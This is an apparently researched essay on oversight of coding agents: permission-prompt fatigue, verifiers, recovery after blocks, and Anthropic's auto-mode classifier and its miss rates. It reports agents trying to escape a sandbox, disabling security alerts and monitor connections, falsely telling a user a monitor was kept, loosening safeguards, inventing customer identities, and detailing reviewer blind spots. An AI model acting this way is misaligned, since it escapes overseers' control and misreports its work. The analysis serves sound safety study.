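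Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past answers and then answer for the user. If a developer carelessly approved the last forty uploads because of a deadline, such a system would learn to keep approving uploads even after the deadline had passed.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that even developers who review code carefully can approve an agent's actions without close review. It found that 64 per cent of respondents often do so for at least one of seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67 per cent among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

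Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and face more prompts. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show whether developers heard about problems before they started approving actions without close review, but it suggests that warnings alone are unlikely to make people read prompts.

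These figures don't count mistakes, since approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about standing rules, and they discarded nearly two-thirds of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, implausibly fast or otherwise suspect, which may have removed some honest answers.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Surveys and experiments measure attention, but not harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports came mostly from issue trackers, where users report software faults. Someone had suffered harm in 158 of the reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 described a weakness without showing damage.

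The researchers labelled the causes of each report, and a report could have several. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, such as deleting files when the user had asked to archive them. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218. Human review contributed to 105, which fall into two overlapping groups:

- In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody saw the harmful action before it ran.
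- In 31 reports, the user saw a prompt that did not make clear what the action would do.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval don't show that it is especially dangerous. They make up 28 per cent of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If sessions in other tools run without prompts about as often, auto-approved sessions appear in the reports roughly as often as they would if prompts made no difference. This comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 tools and an earlier period, and people are more likely to post about a wiped disk than a lost draft. Nobody can calculate the risk of automatic approval from these reports without knowing how many auto-approved sessions went well.

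The 31 reports are useful mainly as examples of what permission prompts show users. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that tested whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to work out from this code that the commands would change one word in one file outside the project.

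Short commands can hide more. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an ordinary command to build a project that includes a component an attacker has tampered with. The component reads the user's private login key while the build runs. A developer could not find this danger by studying the prompt, because it is in the component rather than the text of the command.

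Users cannot tell what a command will do to their files, which Zhong and colleagues call an information gap. They distinguish this from a control gap, the lack of reliable ways to prevent or undo damage. Even a perfectly informative prompt would have left many of the 290 cases unsolved, because human review was not among the causes in 185 of them. In some of these, the agent used a shell command to do something that another part of the software had just forbidden.

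### Too many prompts or too little information

People may approve dangerous actions because they get so many prompts that they stop reading them, or because they read a prompt and still cannot tell what the action will do. These two explanations call for different remedies.

If the number of prompts is the problem, the remedy is to ask less often. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give this explanation for Cursor, a rival coding tool, writing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor and Anthropic both sell an automated reviewer as the alternative, so both have a commercial interest in this explanation. But the decline from 17 to 5 per cent and the practitioners' own accounts support it.

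If people lack information, fewer prompts won't help unless the remaining ones give more detail. A better prompt for the Codex example would show the file's name and the word before and after the change. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing concrete changes may help people judge an action, though these developers could also be more cautious.

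The experiment indicates that fatigue within a session is only part of the problem, since testers who met the dangerous command early still approved it about 83 per cent of the time. Showing fewer prompts might at best keep people as attentive as they were at the start, which would prevent the refusal rate from falling to 5 per cent but leave most dangerous commands approved. Testers may have refused so few commands early on because they lacked information, although Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. They may also have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, and undoing that habit might take weeks of less frequent prompts.

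The remedies can also conflict, because a prompt that explains more takes longer to read. If a useful preview doubled the reading time from 20 to 40 seconds, the 62 prompts in the library example would take 41 minutes instead of 21. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, over 40 per cent of practitioners already skipped the agent's explanations or stopped reading them early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Previews are therefore practical only for a small number of prompts.

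Asking less often means deciding which prompts to drop. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied tools that agents reach through MCP, a standard way of connecting them to outside services, and found that destructive ones can run without anyone's approval. A cautious rule would be to ask about every tool that its maker has not labelled harmless. In the 25 applications the paper examined, that rule would raise the share of cases in which a non-destructive tool triggers a prompt from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. The extra prompts would close one gap in oversight but add to the fatigue that weakens the rest.

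Letting users choose when they are prompted doesn't solve this by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found in an experiment that people who could set rules in advance mostly chose to be asked, then approved many actions that went beyond their original request.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting a command and varying both the number of prompts before it and the information shown with it. If a clear preview of the command's effects helped users catch it more often even after 50 prompts, lack of information would be the more urgent problem. If previews helped only early in a session, tool makers would have to cut the number of prompts first. Wu and colleagues list both effects as hypotheses for future studies to test.

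## What agents do after a check blocks them

Whether false blocks ruin long tasks depends largely on how often agents recover from them. The recovery rates used so far, of up to 95 per cent, were assumptions. Actual rates are hard to measure because a blocked agent can find an acceptable alternative, ask a person, give up, repeat the request or work around the check. A log that records only whether the task finished can't distinguish between these responses.

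### A verifier for customer-service agents

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. A second AI model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return an order. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow a written policy that requires it, for instance, to confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

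The researchers compared three designs:

- With no verifier, the model chooses an action and the software runs it at once.
- With a general verifier, the model plans, proposes an action and then reviews its own proposal in a separate role, looking for common mistakes such as a skipped identity check.
- With a verifier that has policy rules, the process is the same, but the instructions for the review also contain the company's rules.

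When the verifier rejects a proposal, the agent receives the reason and tries again. The study used two small models, GLM-4-9B (9 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion). Each model attempted 165 tasks three times with each design, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still break the rules, for example by cancelling the right order without checking who is asking. Sah and colleagues call this an unsafe success. A safe success has no violation anywhere in the episode. The table gives the overall success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

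| Model and setting | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of the violations that agents proposed, but the rate of safe success never rose much above 5 per cent. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at finding a permitted alternative after a rejection. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), an overhead the researchers call the verifier tax.

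Much of the extra token use comes from planning and reviewing, which take additional model calls at every step even if the verifier approves everything. This part grows with the length of the task. Rejections matter more in the worst cases. GLM-4-9B used about 130,000 tokens in an average airline episode with the general verifier, but one episode in twenty took 355,000 or more.

### Why so few successes counted as safe

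A verifier caught 94 per cent of violations, yet nearly every success by GPT-OSS-20B still contained one, probably because of the kind of violation involved. Invented names and account numbers made up more than 93 per cent of that model's violations in the shop. In one episode, a customer did not want to give personal details and asked for another way to verify the account. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

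That episode had no verifier, but one might well have approved the search. The verifier's instructions required it to approve any search for a customer's identity, because the agent can't verify anyone without such searches. The audit that scored the episodes afterwards counted invented details as a violation, so the low rate of safe success partly reflects the different standards applied by the verifier and the audit. Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary software reject any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. This would need no judgement from a model and would add almost no overhead to each step.

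### How much a rejection cost

The study defines recovery as the share of episodes with an intervention that still ended in success, and reports rates from nearly zero to 21 per cent. The agents failed most tasks overall, so these low rates don't by themselves show that rejections caused the failures. With policy rules in the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 20.9 per cent of airline episodes after a policy rejection, compared with 23.3 per cent of all its airline episodes. GLM-4-9B succeeded in 6.1 per cent of shop episodes after a rejection, compared with 5.5 per cent overall.

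Sah and colleagues also sorted the 1,980 episodes with a verifier by what went wrong. A tool error here means the tool itself rejected a request, for example because the agent filled in a field incorrectly.

| What happened in the episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

If rejections caused the whole difference between the first two rows, they prevented about one success in eight, and the agents recovered from them about 88 per cent of the time. Tool errors prevented nearly two in five. If rejections and tool errors acted independently, about 11.5 per cent of episodes with both would have succeeded. Only 7.7 per cent did, which suggests that a rejection does more harm when an agent is already struggling with tool errors.

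Hard tasks may produce more of both, though. To separate the effect of a block from that of task difficulty, researchers would have to block acceptable actions at random and compare the results.

The 88 per cent figure probably overstates how often agents recover from false blocks. Sah and colleagues don't report how many rejections were mistaken, and recovering from a correct one is easier. In one episode, a customer demanded a refund for a ticket the agent wasn't allowed to refund. The verifier blocked the payment, the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human, and the episode counted as a success. After a false block, the agent still has to complete the task, so it can't succeed by declining the request.

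The results may also be unstable. With a limit of 15 turns, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 20 to 21.5 per cent of shop episodes in the main experiment but only 3.2 per cent in a separate test. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but randomness alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. In the separate test, success rose to 5.2 per cent with a limit of 30 turns and did not improve further with limits up to 80.

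In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on keeping agents' plans safe. They consider the verifier tax the most consequential finding, but they found no independent replication and say it needs one. They also cite four studies from a later, less formal search as corroborating evidence, but they did not assess these in the same way.

The experiment is good evidence that catching violations is not enough to produce safe, finished work. Because the agents could rarely do the tasks in the first place, it is weak evidence about how often a capable agent recovers after a block.

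### A third refusal that counts as approval

The system in the study gave an agent three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the software ran the third anyway so that the episode could continue. In a real product, this design would weaken the check, because an agent could get any action through by proposing it three times.

In the experiment this hardly mattered. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes reached a third rejection. When Sah and colleagues rescored those episodes as failures, the count of successes fell by one. After a single rejection, the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal more than 95 per cent of the time. But that proposal may have been only an apology or a question to the customer, so getting past the verifier was much easier than finishing the task.

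The flaw would matter more on long tasks. Third rejections occurred in 28 of 1,980 episodes, or about 1.4 per cent, and each episode lasted at most 30 turns. If third rejections stayed as common in tasks a hundred times as long, then in about three-quarters of those tasks the software would run at least one action that the verifier had refused three times. Persistent agents would reach the limit more often than these models did. Claude Code's limit on consecutive blocks avoids this flaw, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar rule for its coding agent Codex, under which three consecutive denials interrupt the agent's turn.

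### Recovery in newer systems

Later in 2026, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported higher recovery rates. It simulates a shop in which a customer tries to talk the agent into something the policy forbids. Many tasks also include a request the agent should grant, so an agent that refuses everything does badly. Agents recovered in 91.7 per cent of blocked episodes with one checker and 64.6 per cent with another.

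If those recovery rates applied to single false blocks, an agent facing a 0.4 per cent false block rate would get through 1,000 checks 72 per cent of the time at the higher recovery rate and 24 per cent of the time at the lower. Recovery therefore seems to depend on the check as much as on the agent.

Another result from TACT-Bench suggests why. In legitimate tasks where the checker wrongly blocked an action and never lifted the block, the agent failed 100 times out of 101. A shop may have only one tool that issues refunds, and if the checker keeps blocking it, the agent has no other acceptable way to issue the refund. In such settings, an agent recovers by getting the checker to change its verdict, perhaps by supplying missing information. A coding agent usually has more ways to get the same result.

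*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes software that checks agents' actions against a policy, compared agents that could continue after a denial with agents that could not. Letting them continue raised task success by 16.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 26.7 on another, without increasing the number of successful attacks. It added about a third of a tool turn per task, on the tasks where this was measured. Some of the gain in task success came from the denial message, which helped the agent start again with a cleaner plan. Sah and colleagues likewise recommend that a verifier's feedback include what the agent may do, not only what it did wrong.

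A very small experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows how agents can fail to recover after a refusal. Across five combinations of safeguards, agents finished 18 of 26 runs without recorded harm after a refusal. Under one combination, once the agent had read sensitive data, the safeguards refused every web request and shell command in the harmless test tasks, including commands that only processed a public file. In the shell version of the task, both runs used up all ten steps because each new attempt failed for the same reason as the first. Clusters of failures like this make an average recovery rate misleading.

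In everyday use, Codex found a safer path without asking the user after more than half of its rejections, according to a figure from OpenAI's own staff reported by Claw Times.

These measurements define blocks and recovery differently, so they can't be combined into a single rate. They range from about 50 to just over 90 per cent, so 95 per cent looks optimistic for now. None of them comes from a task with thousands of checks.

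### When persistence becomes a workaround

Recovering better from a block requires persistence, which can also lead an agent to bypass the check. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, but a newer model built for very long tasks often kept going. In one internal test, it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox to publish results it was supposed to share only inside the company.

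OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that looked acceptable individually could together produce a result nobody would have approved. These safeguards were deliberately strict at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. It says this has not weakened them, but it gives no miss rates from before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it improved the monitor or only made it more lenient.

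OpenAI's newer models seem to respect denials more often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in simulated office tasks just after an automated reviewer had denied an action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the denial, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command.

Both models did worse when the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an error message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. Agents may take an explicit refusal more seriously because it includes an instruction not to try anything similar, whereas an access error can look like a technical fault.

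These tests measured whether the agent respected the restriction but not whether it finished the task, so they provide no recovery rate. A benchmark that measures only task completion would count a successful workaround as recovery. To know whether an agent recovers well, researchers need to measure both compliance and completion on the same tasks.

OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. It also simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have continued 54,218 real internal coding tasks, and flagged 34 responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the user asked for an emergency release from unreviewed code, and the agent changed the safeguard blocking it. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing tests. The agent gave the helper more permissions than it needed and turned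 off approval for its individual actions, without asking first.

The 34 flagged responses out of 54,218 amount to about one in 1,600. If each response carried that risk independently, a task with 1,000 responses would have a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged response. Not all of the 34 involved getting around a check.

### Two agents that switched off monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its monitoring during real work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

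On 3 October, an agent that was making a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed the program's connection to the monitor to match an example. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

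According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had never tried to get past a denial in the office test. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Neither account mentions an earlier block, so the agents do not seem to have been reacting to friction. The systems they weakened also watched for misbehaviour instead of approving each action. The cases show that an agent can weaken oversight during routine work, but not that false blocks drive agents to remove checks. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

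### Failing the task instead

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about control of future AI. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. It is asking for feedback (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026) and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

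An agent could still recover by any permitted route under this rule. The rule lowers its chance of finishing only when a block leaves no such route. Suppose an agent gets past 95 of every 100 false blocks, 80 by an acceptable alternative and 15 by a workaround. The table shows its chance of finishing with and without the rule, at a false block rate of 0.4 per cent.

| Checks | Workarounds possible | Fails instead of working around |
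|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.03% |

The rule has little effect on short tasks, but with 1,000 checks it nearly halves the chance of finishing, and a failure near the end can waste many hours of work. Developers can reduce the loss by having the agent save finished parts, continue with whatever does not depend on the blocked action, and ask a person about the rest. But each question takes up someone's attention, and during an overnight run the agent may not get an answer until morning.

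The rule also makes false blocks easier to find, because when an agent stops and reports a block, someone can see what went wrong. If the agent quietly works around a bad check instead, the task finishes and nobody has a reason to repair the check. The person who sees the report may fix the check, or may get tired of failed tasks and switch it off. The decision to weaken a check is then made by people, who can at least be held responsible for it.

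An agent can follow the rule against working around safeguards only if it recognises when it is doing so. OpenAI's two agents read their instructions as permission, so the rule might not have stopped them. OpenAI says it is also making monitoring harder for models to disable, a protection that doesn't depend on how an agent interprets its instructions.

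## An automated reviewer in place of the human

A model that reviews an agent's actions doesn't get tired, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed, but it still misses actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. Its developers have to decide how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false blocks. This tradeoff is visible in Claude Code's auto mode, for which Anthropic has published the classifier's error rates before and after a second stage of review.

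### How an action passes through auto mode

Auto mode sorts actions before any model reviews them. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without review. So do actions that the developer has allowed with a narrow standing rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and undo them later.
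3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

While auto mode is on, the software suspends standing rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule allowing every command that begins with "python". Otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also reviews edits to some sensitive files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings.

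In the date-handling library example, reading and editing files make up 85 of the 102 steps. The classifier would review the other 17, or only five if a standing rule covered the test command.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it lets an action through, the action runs at once. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

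In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

### What the classifier can read

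The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. For example, an agent about to delete a shared branch might write that the branch is definitely its own, and a classifier that read this claim might accept it. Anthropic removes the results because hostile instructions usually reach an agent through a file or web page it reads. A separate scanner looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

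Anthropic tested other combinations. When it added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overreaching actions. When it left out the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a job that a search showed to be the user's from a number the agent made up. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models review the same recorded actions with and without the tool results. When the request spelled out which jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60 per cent of wrongful cancellations without the tool results and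 4 per cent with them. The study did not put hostile text in the results, so it doesn't show whether catching more wrongful cancellations would outweigh the added risk of manipulation.

The classifier, like a person reading a prompt, may be unable to tell from a command what a program does. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the classifier can read it among the agent's actions, but it can't read a script that was already in the project. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second tool, which then steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

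Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a similar danger with tools that looked ordinary but deleted or overwrote project files. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6 per cent for the same agent with no approval. The agent and the reviewing model both came from companies other than Anthropic, so this tests auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models.

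They then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own reviewer, which runs each command in a sandbox, checks what changed and restores the earlier state if it decides to block. Only 6.9 per cent of tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 2.0 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. A stricter threshold could not have achieved this, because the harmful and harmless commands were word for word the same. However, restoring the sandbox can't recall data that has left it, so the network has to stay off during the trial run.

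### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic's published error rates show what the second stage changed.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions inside Anthropic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot block any that the filter let through. It released about 95 per cent of the acceptable flagged actions and about 11 per cent of the dangerous ones.

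In a task with 200 checked actions, all of them acceptable, the filter alone would produce 17 false blocks on average, and both stages together would produce 0.8. Adding the second stage would raise the chance of finishing the task without a false block from about 1 in 50 million to 45 per cent.

Suppose that one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 such tasks, the second stage would prevent about 16,200 false blocks and let through about 21 more dangerous actions, or nearly 800 false blocks prevented for each extra miss. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical miss overwrites a draft, but not if it deletes a customer database.

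The strict filter would also protect people only if they kept it on, because switching the reviewer off lets every dangerous action through. If using the filter alone led more than about 11 per cent of users to switch it off, and nobody switched off the two-stage version, the filter alone would let through more dangerous actions in total than the two stages together. The share switching off could easily be that high, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode in mid-2026.

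The second stage also made the reviewer better at telling dangerous actions from acceptable ones. Suppose again that the scores of acceptable and dangerous actions form two bell curves of equal width. If Anthropic had only raised the filter's threshold until it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of acceptable actions, the miss rate would have risen to about 41 per cent. With step-by-step reasoning, it rose only to 17 per cent. Even with this better reviewer, Anthropic chose to accept more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

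The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter, so its 6.6 per cent figure may look better than it would on new cases. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it comes from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

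In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Feedback after a block and the limit of twenty

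If every block were final, a false block rate of 0.4 per cent would stop more than half of tasks with 200 checks. Claude Code instead returns the block to the agent as the result of the attempted action, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the boundary. If the agent recovers from nine in ten false blocks, they stop about 8 per cent of these tasks.

Anthropic says a false block leads to one retry and the agent usually finds another way, but it doesn't report how often the agent recovers. In most sessions, the feedback names only the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", which helps the agent less than a message explaining what it may do instead.

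The user can also clear many blocks by approving the action in a message. According to Anthropic's documentation, the message has to name the specific danger. For a force-push, the user has to name the branch that the agent may overwrite, not just write "You can force-push." The approval normally covers one action.

The limit of twenty blocks per session still ties the human's workload to the length of the task. False blocks alone reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average, as calculated earlier. If one step in six goes to the classifier, as in the library example, that is about 30,000 steps. With the fast filter alone, false blocks would reach the limit after about 235 checked actions. If the classifier misunderstands a task and blocks one acceptable action in ten, the agent reaches the limit after 200 checks.

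At the limit, Claude Code asks the developer about the action, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves it. The developer's work still grows in proportion to the task, but with one interruption for thousands of checks rather than one for every check.

Anthropic has relaxed the rule for runs with nobody present. In March 2026 it wrote that such a run would end at the limit. According to its current documentation, the software refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. Overnight jobs are more likely to finish this way, but the limit was meant as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and in an unattended run such an agent can now continue.

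### Comparing flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported how auto mode had performed in real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that let Anthropic analyse their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

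These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, 12 of the 10,000 involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 12. If the systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful sessions make up 6.3 per cent of those flagged in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These match Anthropic's percentages, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

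The kind of work may differ too, because users chose their mode. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and verifying each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval looks worse than it is. Session length could instead make auto mode look worse. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which gives it more opportunities to do harm per session. A trial that assigned the mode at random and counted serious harm per task would avoid both problems.

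Gusto also found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false blocks alone could produce this figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block. Someone would have to judge the blocked actions to know whether the blocks were useful.

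### A miss rate of 12 per cent falls to 7

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

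Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it was shown. These attacks were synthetic and more malicious than what agents usually do unprompted, so the 7 per cent figure does not replace the earlier 17 per cent for real overreaching actions. Anthropic doesn't give false block rates from before and after the changes, so the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from blocking more actions. The added information makes some improvement in judgement likely.

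*Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists design questions for automated reviewers, including whether to block an agent when it makes a risky change or only when it runs or publishes the result. Blocking early stops work that might never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the problem.

### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Independent tests of automated review have found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server-maintenance tasks with deliberately vague limits. Its auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

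One cause was that edits inside the project folder, the second tier, never reached the classifier. They made up 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something. When an agent couldn't find the command it expected for deleting old files, it often edited the project's records to get the same result. The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, missing 70.3 per cent of the overreaching ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their results differ from Anthropic's 17 per cent because the tasks were different, and don't contradict it.

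Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks in November 2026 with newer software. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46 per cent of overreaching actions and 37 per cent of acceptable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 overreaching actions in the study, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and the agent included a colleague's files, which only the benchmark's answer key ruled out.

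The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which cannot happen just by moving a threshold. The agents also improved, attempting no overreaching actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. These results are a best case because the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas users who write their own will leave things out.

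Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, an increase that the miss rate does not show.

Defenders of auto mode can answer that its misses should be judged against the alternatives. Bypass mode stops almost nothing, and the paid testers refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. This reply is strong for users who had already stopped reading prompts, but weaker for someone who reads them and knows which files belong to a colleague, because the classifier lacks that information.

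### Computing cost and shared blind spots

Automated review also uses computing power. The verifier in the customer-service experiment, which reviewed a plan at every step, at least doubled the number of tokens used. Auto mode avoids much of that overhead because most actions skip the classifier and few of the rest need the slower stage. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged most subscribers for the checks, but they can still add to the bill on business accounts that pay by usage.

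Waiting time seems manageable. The reviewer that Wu, Chen and colleagues built took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision when it judged only the text of the conversation and command. At that speed, the 17 checks in the library example would take about a minute, compared with 21 minutes for a person to answer 62 prompts. Cost still rises with session length, because longer sessions need more checks and each check may become more expensive, since it sends part of the session's record to the classifier.

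A deeper worry is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a Claude model reviewed a Claude agent, one GPT model reviewed another, and Qwen 3.7 Max reviewed itself. Models from the same company probably share much of their training. If the agent wrongly treats a server as being only for testing, the reviewer may do the same.

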